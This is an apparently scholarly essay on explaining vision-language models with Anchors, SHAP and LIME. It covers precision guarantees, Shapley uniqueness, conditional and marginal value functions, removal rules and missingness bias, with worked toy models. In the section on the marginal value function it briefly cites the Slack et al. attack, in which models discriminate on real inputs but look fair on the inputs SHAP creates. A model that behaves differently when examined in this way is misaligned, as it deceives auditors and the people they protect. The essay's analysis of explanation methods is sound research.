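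The human results on tables were also less one-sided than those on images. When participants predicted whether a model would expect a released prisoner to be rearrested, their precision was 98.1 per cent after one LIME explanation and 97.8 per cent after one anchor, and they answered more than twice as many cases with LIME. After a second explanation, precision fell to 72.9 per cent with LIME and 95.8 per cent with Anchors. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

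Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against treating user performance as evidence of faithfulness applies only partly here. Participants had to predict the model's answers, so a rule that misdescribed the model would have led them to wrong predictions. But if the test questions came from the same perturbation distribution as the rules, the study favoured Anchors, whose rules are selected for high precision on that distribution.

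### Where the guarantee stops

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked Visual7W "What color is the wall?" about the photograph of the dog, and it answered "white". The question contains "What", so the rule found earlier would predict "dog". But that rule came from a seven-word question, and the perturbation distribution preserves length, so the search could not have tried this five-word question. The guarantee therefore covers the question about the toenail in the flowchart but not this one, which a reader who sees only "What" in bold cannot tell.

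The distribution is even stranger for photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues superimposed another image on the superpixels outside the rule. They call the resulting pictures quite unrealistic and concede that such explanations cannot be compared across images.

The released Anchors software also departs from the paper. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that by default it gives each word outside the rule a 50% chance of being replaced with a fixed placeholder, and looks for the shortest valid rule instead of the one with the widest coverage. They proved how a simplified version, which checks every possible rule, behaves on simple text classifiers.

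One of these classifiers calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For a review with "very" four times and "good" once, the anchor contains both words. If "very" appears five times, the anchor contains only "good". The program replaces each occurrence independently, so the chance that at least one of five survives is 1 − 1/32, about 97 per cent, which is above the threshold. With four, the chance is 1 − 1/16, about 94 per cent, which is below it. The released software behaved nearly the same way over 100 runs. The shorter rule meets the definition of an anchor but omits a word required for a positive classification. Anchors would presumably also omit the grass from a photograph in which any one of many patches of it is enough for the model.

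Lopardo and colleagues also compared anchors with the words that mattered most in logistic models trained on three sets of reviews. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 and 0.32 for the other two sets. Among reviews where the model's confidence was below 0.75, the overlap rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When a model is very confident, many short rules preserve its prediction equally well, and the software picks one more or less at random without showing the user the others.

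Predictions near a decision boundary have the opposite problem, because almost any change reverses them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model placed in the higher of two income groups with a probability of 0.57. The anchor needed nine of his twelve attributes, including his country, age group and occupation. Such a rule applies to hardly anybody else and shows little except that the prediction was close. The researchers suggest that LIME may be more useful in these cases, although users may still apply its weights too widely.

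Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input. Suppose a question about the wall had produced the rule that "color" leads to "white". For "What color is the dog?", that rule would predict "white", while the rule for "What" would predict "dog". Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because both rules have high precision. If one occurs, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

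Their argument is sound when both rules share one perturbation distribution. At least one rule is wrong on every input where they conflict, so if each has 95 per cent precision, the overlap can have a probability of at most 5 per cent of their combined coverage. For text, however, each original question has its own distribution. An input that is rare or impossible under both distributions can still satisfy both rules, and then this limit does not restrict how often conflicts occur in real use.

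### The picture outside the rule

The visual question answering anchors came from changing only the question, so they don't show whether the photograph affected the answer, let alone which part of it did. The rule for "What" would be the same whether the model recognised the dog and ignored the rest of the question, or answered "dog" to such questions whatever the picture. Repeating the test with a photograph of something else would distinguish between these explanations.

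*Nothing Else Matters* notes that visual question answering models can be explained through the image, the question or both, and explains them through the question. In the same year, *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) looked for important image regions as well as words, by hiding them and by using the model's gradients. It found that models without an explicit attention mechanism often relied on appropriate words and sometimes on relevant regions. But importance maps do not show which combination of words and regions would have been enough for the answer.

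The definition of an anchor allows a rule to contain both an image region and a word. Finding such a rule would require perturbing the image and the question together and searching over more combinations of components. The rule would not prove that the region and the word interact, since they may contribute separately and both still be necessary to keep an answer's score above the alternatives.

There seems to be no published version of Anchors designed to find such mixed rules. Knab and colleagues' survey links Anchors to superpixels and tabular features, and for visual question answering it cites DIME, an adaptation of LIME. The closest attempt may be UnCLE, the framework Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024) present in *Beyond Attribution*. It replaces superpixels and single words with objects and broader concepts, and uses generative models to produce the altered inputs.

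Liu and colleagues compared ordinary Anchors with the concept version on Qwen2.5-VL, a generative vision-language model, using 250 yes-or-no questions about pictures. Average precision was 75.4 per cent for ordinary Anchors and 93.1 per cent for the concept version, and coverage was 10.5 and 21.8 per cent. Their account does not make clear whether one rule could combine part of the picture with part of the question.

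At 75.4 per cent, the result is surprisingly low for a method with a threshold of 95 per cent, especially as a meaningless rule could easily preserve half of all yes-or-no answers. Perhaps the search returned its best candidate when none met the threshold, or the evaluation used different altered inputs from the search. In either case, the guarantee did not hold in the evaluation.

Computing time is another obstacle for large models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that explaining one sentiment prediction by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took 513 seconds on average. They cut this to 59 seconds by storing unfinished rules from earlier inputs, swapping in the most similar words of the new input, and continuing the search. The average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words, and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues report using δ = 0.6, which, read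 literally, requires only 40 per cent confidence that a rule meets the threshold. With the original paper's 0.05, both times would probably be longer.

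## How SHAP divides a prediction among image regions and words

SHAP gives every component a share of the output, and the shares add up to the whole. It calculates them with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. For a vision-language model, the members are image regions and words. An anchor, by contrast, lists components that together are enough for a prediction, without showing how much each one contributes.

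### Averaging over every order

When we add image regions and words to an empty input one at a time, how much each one changes the prediction depends on which are already there. The Shapley value of a region or word is the average change it makes over every possible order.

The dog example again has three components: the dog region D, the grass region G and the word "dog" W, each 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. An invented model, A, scores the input as

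A = 0.1 + 0.8·D·W + 0.1·G

This example uses the same kind of model as the LIME example, with different numbers. The three components can be added in six orders. In three of these, the word comes before the dog region, so adding the region raises the score by 0.8. In the other three, the region comes before the word and adding it changes nothing. The region's Shapley value is the average over all six orders, which is 0.4. The word also gets 0.4, and the grass gets 0.1 because it always adds 0.1. These values and the starting score of 0.1 add up to 1.0, the score for the complete input.

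Many orders involve the same comparison, so the formula groups them by the set S of components already present:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain component i. M is the number of components and |S| the number in S. The value function v(S) gives the output when only the components in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly those in S come before i. With three components, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when S contains one of them.

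### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Lundberg and Lee justified this division by three properties. Local accuracy requires φ₀ and the attributions to add up to the model's output for the input being explained. Missingness requires any component absent from the original input to get an attribution of zero, so it has no effect on the dog example, where all three components are present. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a component's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall.

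Their theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties is not quite right. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a method that removes the components in one fixed order and credits each with the drop in output when it is removed. This method has all three properties, but for model A it gives the dog region 0.8 and the word 0 if the region is removed first, and the reverse if the word is removed first.

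The missing condition is symmetry, which requires equal attributions for two components that always make the same difference to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee had called it redundant. Van Batenburg proved uniqueness with symmetry included and corrected the weights in the theorem's printed formula, which produce attributions that do not add up to the model's output. These corrections do not change the standard Shapley values.

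The theorem still takes the value function v as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several ways of choosing v, finds that they give very different attributions, and concludes that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. That is a little harsh, since the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing credit once someone has fixed v, but it gives users no way to choose v.

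SHAP also doesn't specify which model output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the signs of attributions and the top-ranked feature can both change depending on whether the output explained is the model's probability, its log odds or its final decision.

The division also depends on the choice of components. With the dog region in one piece, the region and the word got 0.4 each. Suppose a segmentation algorithm cuts the region into two halves. If model A needs both halves to recognise the dog, each half gets about 0.27, as does the word, so the region gets 0.53 in total. If either half is enough, the word gets 0.53 and each half gets 0.13. The complete picture and sentence score 1.0 in every case, but the balance between image and text changes. This affects methods such as MM-SHAP, which add up the shares of each.

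### From LIME's regression to Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values by fitting the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME. It drops the complexity penalty and gives each mask the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where k is the number of components the mask keeps and C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the complete input. In practice, the program requires the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two, which guarantees local accuracy, and fits the rest by weighted least squares.

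LIME gives a mask less weight the more components it removes. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a mask that keeps one component has the same weight as a mask that removes one. For an LXMERT input with 36 objects and eight words, or 44 components, each mask of either kind has a weight of 1/44. A mask that keeps 22 components has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. There are about 2.1 trillion such masks, but their total weight is only 9 per cent of the total for the 44 masks that keep a single component.

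With three components, the kernel gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the six masks between the empty and the complete input. For model A, the resulting surrogate is 0.1 + 0.4·D + 0.4·W + 0.1·G. It matches the model on the empty and complete inputs, but it is off by 0.4 on all four masks that show exactly one of the dog region and the word. For the dog region alone, for example, it predicts 0.5 where the model scores 0.1. The program records these errors, but they cannot be seen from the three attributions.

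Lundberg and Lee argued that LIME generally fails to recover Shapley values because its kernel and penalty are chosen by rule of thumb. They compared the methods on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its inputs and the other using only 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than sampling input orders directly to reach similar accuracy, and LIME's values could differ considerably from both.

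### The dog example under all three methods

Two more invented models show what each method can and cannot distinguish. Model B never compares the image with the word:

B = 0.1 + 0.4·D + 0.4·W + 0.1·G

Model C scores 1 if the dog region and the word "dog" are both visible or both hidden, and 0 otherwise. A real image-text matching model could plausibly score this way, because hiding the dog and deleting "dog" leaves a lawn and a phrase about grass, which still match.

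All results in the table come from arithmetic on these three formulas, not from any published experiment. The LIME row uses the same distance as the earlier LIME example. For Anchors, a score of at least 0.45 counts as "match", each component is visible half the time, and the precision threshold is 0.95.

| Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of D, W, G | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
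| Weights of a linear fit, all eight masks equal | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| That fit's prediction for the complete input (true score 1.0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| R² of that fit | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME weights at σ = 0.5 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.96, 0.96, 0 |
| Anchor | {D, W} | {D} or {W} | {D, W} |
| Coverage | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

SHAP gives identical explanations for A and B, although hiding the word removes the dog region's entire effect in A and does not change it in B. These SHAP values are exact, so using more masks would not distinguish A from B.

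The equally weighted fit also gives A and B the same weights, but its R² of 0.67 for A indicates that the components' effects do not simply add up. The R² does not show which components interact.

LIME with a narrow kernel also distinguishes the two models, because its weights change with kernel width for A but not for B. Running LIME at two widths therefore tests for interactions with little computation.

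Anchors distinguishes A from B because A outputs a match only when both the region and the word are present, while B outputs one when either is present. The software would return just one of B's two rules. The difference depends on the cut-off of 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.7, B also outputs a match only when both are present, so both models have the anchor {D, W}.

SHAP is most misleading on model C. Hiding either the dog region or the word lowers the score from 1 to 0, yet both have a Shapley value of zero. Adding the region lowers the score by 1 if the word is still hidden and raises it by 1 if the word is already present, so the changes cancel. A reader would naturally conclude that the model ignores both. Anchors does not give this false impression, but it cannot distinguish model C from model A.

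Four queries with the grass visible are enough to distinguish all three models. The interaction formula for the dog region and the word gives 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. Methods such as FIxLIP build on this by assigning values to pairs of components.

### Two ways to fill in what is missing

Lundberg and Lee defined the value function as a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that agree with the original on every visible component. Kernel SHAP does something simpler. It treats the components as independent and fills the gaps with content from other inputs, whatever is still visible. This gives the marginal expectation, which some papers call interventional. The two are

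conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where x_S is the visible part of the original, X is a random input from the data and X_rest is the part of it that fills the gaps.

The two versions agree only if the components are independent. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used software computes the marginal version. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also describes the marginal version as the most common. A "SHAP value" from that software is therefore usually not the quantity that the 2017 paper defined.

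*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the difference with a model that uses only one of two correlated features. For a similar example with photographs, suppose a model outputs 1 if there is a dog and 0 otherwise, and ignores grass. Half of all photographs show a dog, and grass appears in 90 per cent of those with a dog and 10 per cent of those without.

For a photograph with both a dog and grass, the marginal version gives the dog 0.5 and the grass 0. In the conditional version, grass raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 because a dog is probably there too, so the grass gets 0.2 and the dog 0.3. These values correctly reflect how dogs and grass occur together in the photographs, but they would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the model relies on the background, as the husky classifier did.

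Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. Seven of its ten inputs had no influence on the output, yet the conditional version gave them nonzero attributions. They also noted that when none of the explained input's values occur elsewhere in the data, whichever feature comes first identifies the input and receives all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution. Image regions would nearly always have this problem, since the exact pixels of a dog's ear rarely recur in another photograph. Conditional explanations of images therefore need a model of which pictures are plausible.

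*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the marginal version because setting an input to a chosen value is a causal intervention, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) advises against the conditional version whenever features are correlated, because it treats correlation as causation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that only the marginal version guarantees an attribution of zero to a feature that never changes the prediction.

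One argument for the conditional version is that the marginal one creates strange inputs. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) notes that some combinations of features never occur, so no data can show what the model ought to output for them, and any choice is "completely subjective". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) also notes that a model may use one feature as a stand-in for another, as when a lender's model uses neighbourhood in place of race. An auditor may then want an explanation that attributes part of a prediction to race, even if changing race alone has no effect on the output.

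Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version requires a separate distribution for each of the 2^M sets of visible features. With this version, adding an exact copy of one feature to a two-feature dataset can also change the other feature's attribution, even though the model behaves identically on all real data. They describe a proposal that allows only orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy receives no attribution. This gives up symmetry and requires knowing which feature causes which.

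The marginal version has a different weakness: it depends on the model's output for inputs unlike any it saw in training. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and others that exploits this. The attackers built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

The marginal version seems the better starting point for finding out what a vision-language model responds to, since it does not credit the grass just because dogs often appear on it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) frames the choice similarly in its title, and reports that the conditional version is substantially harder to compute.

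### How many queries it takes

An input with 44 components, like LXMERT's, has too many possible masks to compute exact Shapley values. The simplest approximation samples random orders of adding the components. Each order requires running the model on 43 partly masked inputs, so 100 orders take about 4,300 queries. If a component adds either 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, as the dog region does in model A, the standard error of its estimate after 100 orders is 0.04. Reducing this to 0.01 would take 1,600 orders and almost 69,000 queries.

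A marginal value function can multiply the number of queries again, because it averages the model's output over several background inputs for every mask. With 100 background pictures, the 4,300 queries become 430,000. Filling each gap with one fixed replacement, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, avoids the extra queries but makes the explanation depend on that replacement.

Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a network that classifies handwritten digits, treating every pixel as a component. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), the SHAP software averaged 281 seconds per digit on a similar task.

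Users can easily overlook a poor approximation. Kernel SHAP forces the attributions to add up to the output no matter how few masks it samples, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

### Published objections and how well they hold up

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the model outputs 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0.

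Both features are 1 in the input to be explained, so the first alone determines the output. But if all four possible inputs are equally likely, the first feature's Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 0.25. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, much as they do in model C.

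One reply is that Shapley values and relevance in this sense measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because earlier work had claimed that a feature without influence would receive zero. But the second feature does influence the model when the first is 0. Its value of 0.25 correctly describes an average over inputs, but it does not show which features are enough to fix this particular prediction. An anchor is better suited to showing that.

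In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. Their function gives a set of features the value 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, so a set with value 1 is in effect an anchor with 100 per cent precision. With the 0.45 cut-off, this would correct the scores for model C, giving the dog region and the word 0.5 each instead of 0. It would not distinguish model A from model B, because the region and the word would also get 0.5 each in both.

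Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the old and new definitions on eleven datasets, scoring overlap from 0 to 1. Average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of flower measurements and 0.70 on another simple one, so their claim of essentially no correlation is too strong for some of their own results. Overlap was 0 on 20 images of handwritten digits, but two methods that each choose five pixels from several hundred could easily choose different ones. Disagreement between two definitions of importance also doesn't show which of them is wrong.

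Kumar and colleagues object to how Shapley values treat products. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, they all get the same attribution, whatever their sizes. For a product of 0.1 and 10, each gets 0.5. The dog region and the word in model A share their joint effect equally for a similar reason. Splitting the credit equally is defensible when neither component could produce the effect alone, but it doesn't show that the effect was joint. Lundberg and Lee themselves named interaction effects as a promising next step.

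A related objection is to additivity, which requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their separate attributions. Kumar and colleagues consider it a mathematical convenience with little meaning for models that are not themselves sums. Some proofs depend on it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), for example, derives the Shapley value from three conditions plus linearity, which includes additivity. Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by arguing that attributions impose a linear form on the model anyway, so they should preserve any linear structure it has. The objection to additivity also has limited force against the 2017 theorem, because Lundberg and Lee adapted Young's proof, which uses consistency instead.

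Another objection is that Shapley values may not answer the question readers have. Kumar and colleagues note that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values instead explain the difference between the model's output and its average output, and there may be no actual input that produces that average. Using a specific alternative as the reference, such as a photograph without a dog, answers this objection, but the explanation then depends on which alternative is chosen.

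Shapley values are also a poor guide to how to change an input. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. The person might take that large positive value as a reason to increase x further, but any change to x would lower the score.

Lundberg and Lee offered evidence that people find Shapley values intuitive. They asked participants to divide a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, given that the score was 2 with both symptoms, 5 with only one and 0 with neither. In another task, participants divided $5 among three men who had earned it based on the best of their individual scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. SHAP gives each symptom 1 and the men $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers, from 30 and 52 people respectively, agreed with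 SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that uses a network's internals.

This supports the plausibility of Shapley values rather than their faithfulness, since the participants already knew how the scores worked. Giving each symptom a value of 1 also hides the odd fact that a second symptom lowers the sickness score by 3. Kumar and colleagues cite later studies in which data scientists misunderstood and over-trusted SHAP's output, and in which SHAP did not demonstrably help users judge whether predictions were correct.

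Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on attribution methods that, like SHAP, are linear and produce attributions that add up to the output. For reasonably flexible classes of models, including neural networks, such a method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, though the theorem doesn't show that this happens for most photographs and questions. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. In the dog example, that could mean testing whether hiding the dog matters less once the word "dog" is removed, which takes the same four queries that distinguished models A, B and C.

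## What counts as a missing image region or a missing word

Researchers must choose a removal rule for the dog region and another for the word "dog" before they can run the four queries that distinguish models A, B and C on a real model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that no attribution method avoids such choices, and that researchers should report them alongside every heatmap.

### Six ways to remove a dog

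Later methods add their own removal rules to those of LIME and Anchors. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) blacks out squares of the picture and replaces words with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. FIxLIP, from *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), stops the text encoder from attending to a hidden word and also assigns values to pairs of components. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) leaves the text unchanged and hides regions that the model's own image encoder groups together. Lindl and colleagues tried LIME with inpainting, which fills hidden regions with generated content.

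The table applies these rules to the photograph of the dog on the lawn and the sentence "a dog on the grass".

| Method | In place of the dog | In place of the word "dog" | What the explanation measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A flat grey shape | Nothing: "a on the grass" | The effect of painting over a region or striking out a word |
| Anchors | Part of another photograph | A similar noun: "a horse on the grass" | Whether the label survives when everything outside the rule changes |
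| MM-SHAP | Black squares | A mask token | Contributions compared with a black picture and a row of placeholders |
| FIxLIP | A fixed baseline suited to the encoder | A gap that attention skips | The effect of tokens and pairs, usually with most of the input intact |
| Semantic regions | Blank pixels | No change | The effect of areas that the image encoder groups together |
| Inpainting | Invented lawn | No change | The effect of plausible content in the dog's place |

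Some of these rules remove less than they appear to. When LIME greys out a superpixel that follows the dog's edge, it removes the fur and face but keeps the outline. Square regions hide the outline but also cover some of the lawn.

The mask token has a similar weakness, because LXMERT and ALBEF both learned to predict masked words during training. If "dog" is masked in the caption while the dog is still in the picture, such a model may well treat the gap as "dog", and the word's attribution score will then be too low. CLIP learned only to match whole captions with pictures, so a placeholder probably has no particular meaning for it.

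The composites that Anchors produces are much stranger. Ribeiro and colleagues built some of them around parts of a beagle. Inception still gave "beagle" a probability above 90 per cent for some pictures in which the dog was underwater, in the sky or had a human body. These composites show that legs and dry land are not essential to the label, but they are weaker evidence about what the network uses in an ordinary photograph.

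Baniecki and colleagues argue that heavy masking makes pictures unrecognisable and captions ambiguous, so they let FIxLIP favour masks that keep most of the input. This works poorly when the picture contains the same evidence many times. If any one of 40 grassy patches is enough for the model, hiding a few of them doesn't change its output, and each patch gets a value near zero.

Inpainting comes closest to producing a photograph without a dog. It resembles conditional SHAP because the new content depends on what is still visible. This dependence is a problem when a mask covers the dog's head but not its body, because a good generative model will paint another head and the original will seem unimportant. Sridhar, Xue and Wong also warn in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) that elaborate replacements can introduce their own artefacts.

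### Squares, objects and semantic regions

How an image is divided into regions matters as well as what replaces the missing ones. Cafagna and colleagues criticize grids for cutting objects into pieces and mixing each piece with its background. They call the grid squares superpixels, although the squares are drawn without regard to the image's content.

Their alternative starts from the activations in the image encoder's last layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns, extracts a chosen number of patterns from these activations. Each pattern gives a heatmap over the picture, and a threshold turns each heatmap into a region. One more region covers the rest of the picture. Kernel SHAP then treats the regions as its components.

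Cafagna and colleagues tested masking image regions on OFA, a generative vision-language model, and found that 8 to 12 regions worked well. Eleven regions have only 2,048 possible masks, so a program can try them all. A grid of 256 squares has so many possible masks that 2,048 would be a tiny sample.

The regions match meaningful parts of a picture less often than their name suggests. In a photograph of a person drinking, three of the ten regions corresponded to the face, the glass and the shirt, while several others traced edges and corners of the picture. Across 1,000 pictures, the regions overlapped by an average of 0.77 per cent of the pixels. In one example, which the researchers chose for its effect, assigning the shared pixels to a single region visibly changed the explanation. If the output depends only on the objects in the masks, such a small change to the masks should hardly matter.

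The method multiplies the region's Shapley value by the heatmap. Darker and lighter areas within the region therefore reflect the strength of the activations, but no query tested those areas separately.

Fourteen AI researchers rated explanations for 40 pictures on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. Explanations using semantic regions scored better than those using squares for detail (2.18 against 2.46) and satisfaction (2.32 against 2.51), while completeness was nearly equal (2.50 against 2.48). The raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were judging how plausible the explanations seemed, since they did not know how OFA had reached its answers.

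For about a tenth of these pictures, semantic regions and squares led to different explanations. OFA answered "on a dirty road" when asked where one picture was taken. With semantic regions, the road counted in favour of the answer and the person and animals counted against it. The explanation based on squares partly contradicted this. The ratings cannot show which explanation was right.

Extracting regions from activations requires access to the model, so the method is no longer model-agnostic. It also works poorly with object detectors like the one LXMERT uses, because their boxes overlap too much. Cafagna and colleagues suggest using a separate segmentation model in such cases. They used STEGO, which usually finds fewer than ten regions. These regions can be more precise, but they don't show how the explained model divides the picture. PixelSHAP also gets its object masks from outside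 the model.

### When the model reacts to the mask

Image networks usually learn from whole photographs, so their training does not determine how they should treat a photograph with parts missing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the resulting distortion "missingness bias". They blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and ran it through ResNet-50. This is a convolutional network, which slides filters across the image and needs a value for every pixel. It classified the photograph as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were missing.

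A Vision Transformer can run on an incomplete set of patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped the missing patches' tokens from the input to ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, and kept the remaining tokens in their original positions. ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug".

They repeated the comparison on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. With half the patches missing at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed evenly spread. Even with a quarter missing, ResNet-50's new labels had little to do with the original ones. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first.

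The two networks differed in both architecture and removal rule, which makes the main comparison hard to interpret. A further test therefore blacked out patches for ViT-S as well. ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens, so both architecture and removal rule matter. Replacing black with the average colour or random colours didn't help ResNet-50 much. Blurring reduced the bias but left information behind, since a person could still roughly identify a completely blurred picture.

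Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different filling colours and 1,000 masks per explanation. For ResNet-50, the top patches under two colours overlapped hardly more than randomly selected patches would. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, because 1,000 masks are not many for estimating 196 weights. The explanations for ViT-S agreed perfectly because the masked patches were dropped as tokens, so the filling colour could not affect the result.

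A deletion test was more informative. The researchers removed the patches ranked highest by each of four explanations: the network's own, one from the same architecture trained with another random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ViT-S, removing the patches chosen by its own explanation changed predictions fastest. On ResNet-50, predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. This doesn't prove that LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 were worthless, because the test used the same black patches and so had the same bias.

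The problem persists with larger components. Jain and colleagues hid the people in 21,634 photographs, except where another object's bounding box overlapped them. An unbiased rule for hiding them should leave a model's labels for the other objects mostly unchanged. ViT-S kept those labels more consistently than ResNet-50, which suggests that hiding whole objects can also disturb predictions about the rest of the picture.

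Vision Transformers are not immune, however. Sridhar and colleagues trained one to detect tumours in brain scans. In one scan, blacking out irrelevant patches changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An explanation based on such outputs could credit healthy tissue with evidence for the tumour. They measure the bias over a whole dataset as

bias = D_KL(label frequencies on masked inputs ‖ label frequencies on intact inputs)

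where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of frequencies are identical. A positive value isn't always a fault, since a random mask sometimes covers the tumour and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer. But the shift towards "healthy" persisted when the researchers avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

Neither group tested a model that compares a picture with a sentence. Many such models use similar image encoders, so the bias probably affects them too, though its size may differ. Masked inputs can also be distinguished from ordinary ones, which makes attacks like the one on Kernel SHAP possible.

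### Changing the model to suit the mask

Dropping tokens avoids having to choose a fill colour, but it requires access to the network's internals. Someone who can only send images to a commercial model has to fill the missing region with something.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on incomplete images. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, and LIME explanations of the retrained network did best in the deletion test. But the retrained network is a different model, so explanations of its predictions may not apply to the original.

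Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its output with

z′ = Wz + b

where z holds the network's raw scores for the classes. They fit W and b so that the corrected output for a masked input gives the label that the network gave for the intact one. They tested this on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. For text, they used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The correction often reduced the bias as much as retraining or attention masks did, or more. Filling images with the average colour gave inconsistent results.

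A simple adjustment can therefore remove much of the shift in labels, but this doesn't show that the corrected explanations are more faithful. The fitting treats every change of label as an error, even when the label changes because the mask covers the tumour. On the brain scans, the components that LIME and SHAP ranked highest became better at preserving the original prediction by themselves, but the correction had been fitted to preserve predictions on masked inputs. The corrected explanations also describe the network and its correction together. Computing the correction requires raw scores, which some commercial services don't provide.

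### What removal cannot test

Even a perfect removal rule can only take things away. If a photograph shows three dogs and the sentence is "three dogs on the grass", hiding one dog tests whether the model still accepts the sentence when only two are visible. Masking cannot add a fourth dog, so the explanation cannot show whether the model would accept the sentence for any number of dogs above two.

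Spatial relations pose a similar problem. For "a dog to the left of a ball", hiding the dog or the ball may lower the score whether the model uses their positions or only their presence. Mirroring the picture would distinguish these cases, but components that can only be present or absent cannot represent a mirrored picture. They also cannot represent a different word order, such as "the cat chases the dog" for "the dog chases the cat". A style that covers the whole picture, like the sepia tone, has no component of its own either.

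These limits matter because models often ignore such details. Parcalabescu and Frank tested CLIP on pictures paired with two captions, one correct and one with a single phrase changed to make it wrong. CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 88.8 per cent of cases when the captions differed in a noun, 64.3 per cent when they differed in a spatial relation, and about 62 per cent when they differed in a number. Guessing would give 50 per cent. LXMERT scored 45.8 per cent when the wrong caption swapped the participants in an action. A heatmap that highlights both the dog and the ball looks convincing even if the model's score hardly depends on where they are.

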